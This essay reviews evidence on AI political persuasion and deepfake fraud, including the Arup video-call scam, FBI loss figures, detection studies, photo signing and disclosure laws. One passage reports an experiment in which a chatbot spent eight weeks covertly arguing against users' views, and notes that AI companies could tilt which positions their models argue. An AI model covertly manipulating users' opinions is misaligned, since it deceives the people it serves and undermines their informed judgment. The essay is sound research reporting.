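Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether expert humans could be more persuasive than AI. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. In text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, the debaters moved people's views on British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI's effect was 4.6 points larger. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The canvassers and the AI then tried to persuade people to donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus they could otherwise keep.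 Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

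All these participants had agreed to a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary life by assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group had eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The open conversation shifted support for the policy by the equivalent of 21 percentage points, compared with one point for the eight weeks of quiet persuasion.

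This gap matters in a close election. Trump won Pennsylvania in 2024 by about 120,000 votes, so Harris needed to convert about 60,000 of his 3.5 million voters there. At a rate of one in a hundred, she would have converted only 35,000 even if she had reached all of them. At 21 in a hundred, she would have needed fewer than 300,000 conversations. Both rates are generous, because a vote for president is harder to change than an opinion on one economic policy. Still, the main difficulty is getting people to have the conversation.

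### How much personalization adds

Rutt's forecast requires LLMs to be persuasive, and to be more persuasive when they tailor messages to each voter. If one good message works about as well on everybody, a campaign gains little from information about individual voters.

Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard argue in *Slopaganda* (2025) that personalization sets AI propaganda apart, since earlier bots could repeat a message endlessly but couldn't adapt it to each reader. They think the panic over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that claimed to target voters by personality in 2016, was unjustified because its methods were crude. LLMs are better at tailoring messages, and in a close election even a small effect on many people could matter.

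The largest experiment, the *Science* study, suggests that the effect of personalization is small. Giving an LLM personal information about the participant added less than one point. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts gave GPT-4 data on people's demographics and politics and had it write a message for each of them. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones did not work significantly better than the others. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) found a benefit from matching people with the best of several existing messages on one of the two issues they tested, but using more than one trait to choose the message added nothing. A campaign may therefore get most of the benefit of tailoring from knowing one trait, such as whether a voter is a Republican.

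The best evidence for Rutt's view comes from a smaller experiment in which Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political leaning, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as the humans.

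An LLM can also personalize without any data from a platform, by responding to what a person says. GPT-4 talked people out of conspiracy theories this way in the 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. Rutt described a different method, in which ads work better because platforms have studied their users. A campaign that relied on conversation wouldn't need to buy anyone's data, but it would need voters who were willing to talk.

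### Whether people want more propaganda

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known argument against fears like Rutt's in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They argued that supply never limited misinformation. People who want it can already find more than they can read, and most others see little of it because they get their news from mainstream sources. Cheaper production therefore adds material that few people are looking for. They were also skeptical about personalization, partly because a tailored message still has to get someone's attention.

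Much of the later evidence agrees with them. The Iranian group had no trouble writing posts, but hardly anyone responded. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that an LLM could win over a voter for $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for normal campaigning. But they found normal campaigning much easier to scale, because it doesn't depend on getting people to chat with a bot. People also may not pass on what an LLM tells them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, their revised account of the conspiracy experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reported that talking to a debunking model greatly improved the mock social media posts participants wrote, while talking to a model that promoted a conspiracy theory had little effect on the posts.

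Simon has since acknowledged how persuasive the models have become, but argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that it may be harder to turn this ability into real influence.

The skeptics' case is weaker if it relies on people spotting falsehoods. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. Getting attention may also become easier, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and whoever controls a popular chatbot already has an audience.

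Rutt described a different danger to Crowe, in which two campaigns compete to use the same technology. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could favor one side by choosing which positions their models will argue for. The experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla is the closest test of that so far, and it moved opinion by only one point. Eight weeks is short compared with the years that people may spend with the same chatbot. But if most of the effect fades within months, as it did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a longer campaign might not have a much larger effect.

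## Deepfakes: impersonation and faked recordings

On The Jim Rutt Show in March 2024, Rutt told Vance Crowe about an employee who had wired $5 million to criminals after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Rutt said that the fake looked just like the real man, and that the employee had no doubt this was his boss because he "could interact with him".

Rutt was probably thinking of a fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm. Hong Kong police had announced the case that February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. If he meant this case, the loss was about five times what he said, and the employee hadn't interacted with anybody.

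### How the Arup fraud worked

The employee worked in finance at Arup's Hong Kong office. In mid-January he got a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and concerned a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. He was suspicious, but on a video call he saw what looked like the officer and several colleagues. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts. Fortune (2024) reported that he learned the truth about a week after the first message, when he checked with head office.

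Everyone on the call except the employee was fake. The criminals had copied the executives from video and audio on YouTube, a police superintendent said, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). They had also recorded the whole meeting in advance. In the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, the security secretary said the fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. The employee remembered the "CFO" mostly giving instructions and leaving in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*.

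A recording can pass for a live call if one side does all the talking, and an employee taking orders from a chief financial officer may not expect to say much. The secrecy gave him a reason not to ask around, and the familiar faces suggested his colleagues already knew. People who have learned to distrust email also tend to think seeing someone's face is a good way to check.

The interactive version Rutt described soon appeared. By December 2024, the FBI was warning about criminals who posed as company executives in real-time video chats, according to the technology news site TechTarget.

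In November 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over a more elaborate scheme that allegedly took $129 million. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the alleged method. Someone posing as the chief executive asked an employee, usually in accounts, to help with a confidential deal by contacting lawyers at a large international firm. The conspirators played the lawyers too, which made the story more believable, because an employee who speaks to the lawyers may feel that he has checked it. One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script, titled "Lawyer Call", for persuading victims not to talk to their coworkers. Rutt, a former telephone hacker, would have recognized most of these tactics.

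### The family code word

Rutt recommended that families agree on a code phrase and a reply. If a caller says that a daughter is in jail in Omaha and needs $5,000 for bail, the parent says the phrase and waits for the right reply. The FBI gave similar advice that December.

Listening carefully is not a reliable way to detect a cloned voice. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. Cloning is also cheap. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS just before the 2024 American election, estimated that half an hour of audio in a chosen person's voice cost less than $10.

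A code word still works when the fake is perfect, because the criminal can't learn it from YouTube, but someone has to remember to ask for it. A voice note gives the listener less chance to ask than a call does. One Hong Kong man lost about $1.27 million to criminals who sent him WhatsApp voice notes in his father's voice, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’*.

Companies can do much the same by calling back on a number they already have, rather than one the caller supplies. Arup's employee discovered the fraud by checking with head office, and doing so a week earlier would have prevented the loss. Hong Kong police also suggested asking a video caller to turn their head and watching for glitches, but this will probably become less useful as the software improves.

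### Whether the fraud has increased

Rutt told Crowe that such scams "will only increase." He was almost certainly right, but official figures aren't yet enough to tell by how much. The FBI's annual internet crime report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI, so there is no earlier total to compare. Most of the figures below come from SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), and the total for romance scams is from IC3, the FBI center that collects the complaints.

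| Type of fraud, 2025 | Losses linked to AI | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise | Over $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1% |
| Confidence and romance | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| All internet crime | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4% |

"Business email compromise" includes scams in which someone poses as an executive and orders a payment. Calls from someone posing as a relative in trouble cost victims about a further $5 million. The two scams Rutt described therefore made up only about 4% of the AI-linked losses.

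Most of the money went to investment fraud, in which criminals use fake celebrity endorsements and chatbots that can keep up thousands of conversations at once. These chatbots resemble the personalized propaganda Rutt expected in politics, but they sell fake investments. Older people accounted for $352 million of the AI-linked losses, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans.

The FBI's figures count only people who complained and mentioned AI, so they miss anyone who never realized that a voice was fake. The total also includes scams that used AI to write messages, so it isn't a count of deepfakes. The alleged $129 million scheme shows how rough the figures are. That amount is more than four times what American businesses reported losing to AI-assisted email fraud in all of 2025, although the scheme's victims may have paid over a longer period.

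The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the reported figure, which is about the same ratio as in the federation's estimate for all online crime. The AI estimate therefore probably reflects a general assumption about how many victims don't report the crime, not separate evidence about AI.

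The FBI received more than 9,000 AI-related complaints in the first seven months of 2025, according to DeltaPlex News' *FBI Warns of Rising Holiday Scams Driven by AI*. If the FBI counted complaints the same way all year, the monthly rate roughly doubled after July.

Hong Kong police figures are a reason for caution about the more dramatic claims. The legislator had cited a study reporting a tenfold rise in deepfake scams within a year. The security secretary replied that police had received three deepfake fraud cases since they began counting in 2023. The Arup case accounted for about 98% of the money involved.

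### Photoshop and the Imran Khan robocall

Deepfakes can also serve as false evidence, which Rutt discussed with Alex Fink of Otherweb on The Jim Rutt Show in 2024. An engineer who worked for Fink in Pakistan got a robocall on the day of that February's election. A voice like that of Imran Khan, the jailed former prime minister, told him to boycott the vote. The engineer guessed that the caller wasn't Khan, but Fink was "pretty sure" that many other people had stayed home.

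Fink was passing on one employee's story and offered no evidence about turnout. Fact-checkers did find fake audio online around that time of Khan calling for a boycott. Even so, candidates his party supported won more seats than any other group. The party was also using AI to clone Khan's voice, with his approval, so that he could give speeches from prison, and voters who had heard those speeches had some reason to believe a robocall.

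Fink thought people still trusted recordings out of habit, because recordings used to be hard to fake. Rutt wondered how new this was. He remembered similar fears about photographs when Photoshop came out, and said "the world did not end over that one." He dated this to the 1980s. Adobe released Photoshop in 1990, but the worry is older. In 1982 *National Geographic* upset readers by moving two pyramids closer together for its cover.

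Fink replied that Photoshopped images were crude enough that he could zoom in and find the mistake, such as a face lit from the wrong side or a missing shadow. AI makes the whole image at once, and he thought the results were now indistinguishable from real photographs.

### How well people and software spot fakes

Most people were never as good at spotting fakes as Fink, who had spent years building cameras. In 2017 Sophie Nightingale, Kimberley Wade and Derrick Watson showed people ordinary photographs, some of which the researchers had altered with conventional editing. The participants recognized about 60% of the altered photographs and often couldn't say what was wrong with them.

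Ordinary viewers do no better with AI-made media. CSIS asked nearly 1,300 people to tell it from real media, and they were right 51.2% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. They did worst on still images (49%) and best on video with sound (55%). Only 10.7% recognized the most convincing fake photograph as fake. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 55%, which was not clearly better than guessing.

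Experts have lost less of their ability to spot fakes than Fink thought. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detection software on fakes that were circulating in 2024. Freely available detectors had done well on older test sets, but on these fakes a standard accuracy score fell by 45% to 50%. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Trained people could therefore still find flaws in the 2024 fakes, but generators have improved since, and an accounts clerk on a video call has no forensic analyst to check it.

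Rutt's comparison with Photoshop works better for politics than for fraud. Kapoor and Narayanan think the deceptive election fakes of 2024 didn't need AI. Criminals gain much more from AI, because it lets them impersonate an employee's boss in a meeting, which Photoshop couldn't do.

### Watermarks and signed photographs

Rutt doubted that watermarks would solve the problem, because small changes to an image can defeat them. Fink preferred to prove that real photographs are real. In his scheme, the camera calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on the whole image. It encrypts the checksum with a private key that only the manufacturer controls and stores the result in the image file. Anyone can then decrypt it with the manufacturer's public key, calculate the checksum again, and compare the two checksums. If they differ, somebody has changed the image.

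A standard called C2PA works similarly. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the coalition behind it in 2021. Editing programs can add their own signed entries, so a newspaper can crop a photograph and show that it did nothing else. In 2023, Leica sold the first camera with the feature built in. Sony, Nikon and Canon then added it to some professional models, and in 2025 Google's Pixel 10 phone began signing every picture taken with its camera app. OpenAI and other companies use the standard to label their AI-generated images.

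So far, labeling has been weakest after the picture leaves the camera. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a labeled AI video to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. The cameras have had problems too. Nikon withdrew its certificates in September 2025 after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image it hadn't taken.

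California passed a law that year to increase adoption. It requires large platforms to show users such provenance data from 2027, and makers of new cameras and phones to offer it from 2028. Until most devices sign their pictures, viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing signature. Fink said that without signatures people would have to assume every image was fake, but they would then be rejecting nearly all the real ones.

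### Fair witnesses and the liar's dividend

Rutt's own idea, which he called "just a hack," came from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, in which professional "fair witnesses" memorize events and testify to them. In Rutt's version, the witness would attend an event for five or ten dollars, make a separate recording, and post it under their own name. Whoever published the original recording could link to the witness's. The two wouldn't match exactly, but they would be close enough to show that the event had happened.

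Fink pointed out that the recordings people argue about are often leaks. In 2012 somebody secretly filmed Mitt Romney telling donors that 47% of Americans depended on the government. Romney would not have invited a witness to confirm the video, since he had an interest in being able to call it fake. Fink thought the idea would suit press events, where the organizers want people to believe the recording.

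The advantage Romney would have had is now called the liar's dividend, a term the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined in 2018. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as one of them. The Stanford law professor Nate Persily said in Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI and democracy* that in the 2024 elections, politicians called true material fake more often than voters fell for deepfakes. He considers such denials the deeper problem, because most of what people see is true and they need to be able to believe it.

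In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing a scandal as misinformation, in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. The excuse won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen video. The researchers ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was common, so the excuse may work better against video now.

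Having many independent recordings of an event helps against this kind of lie. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph from Detroit. News agencies and people who were there had their own pictures and video, and reporters quickly showed that he was wrong. Rutt had complained to Fink in the same conversation that it was nuts to have 50 photographers taking the same dull picture of a president at a lectern. Those photographers already do the job of his fair witnesses, which nobody was there to do for the Romney video.

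### Making it a crime to pass off AI as human

Crowe asked Rutt whether people would one day mark their work as human, like a wax seal. In reply, Rutt said the philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed making it a felony, as serious as forgery, to use AI to impersonate a human without saying so. Rutt expected companies to be able to automate phone support within a year or two, and under this rule they would have to tell callers that the voice was a machine.

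Rutt did not think the rule should cover everything AI writes. Two days after ChatGPT came out, he used it to write a letter resigning from an advisory board, and he felt no need to mention this. He had told ChatGPT what to say and read the letter before sending it, so he considered himself responsible for the letter.

Dennett's article, *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (*The Atlantic*, May 2023), goes further than Rutt's summary. Dennett compared fake people to fake money and wanted to outlaw making fake people or passing them along, with severe penalties. He thought they threatened democracy because citizens can't give informed consent if they don't know whom they are dealing with. To make the ban workable, he suggested a watermark like the pattern that stops photocopiers from copying banknotes. Rutt's doubts about watermarks would apply to this proposal.

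The law has moved toward requiring disclosure, with much lighter penalties. Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Those who publish deepfakes generally have to label them. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but the act doesn't make a violation a crime.

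California had a narrower rule four years before Dennett's article. Since July 2019 it has been illegal there to use an undisclosed bot online to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote. The rule doesn't cover bots that mislead people for other reasons, or Rutt's example of a voice on the telephone.

These laws mostly affect businesses that intend to obey them. Whoever robbed Arup was already committing a serious crime and was unlikely to add a label because the law required it. Dennett's proposal could do more against such people, because it would also punish the companies that make the tools. But it would be hard to enforce against the open models that Rutt favored.
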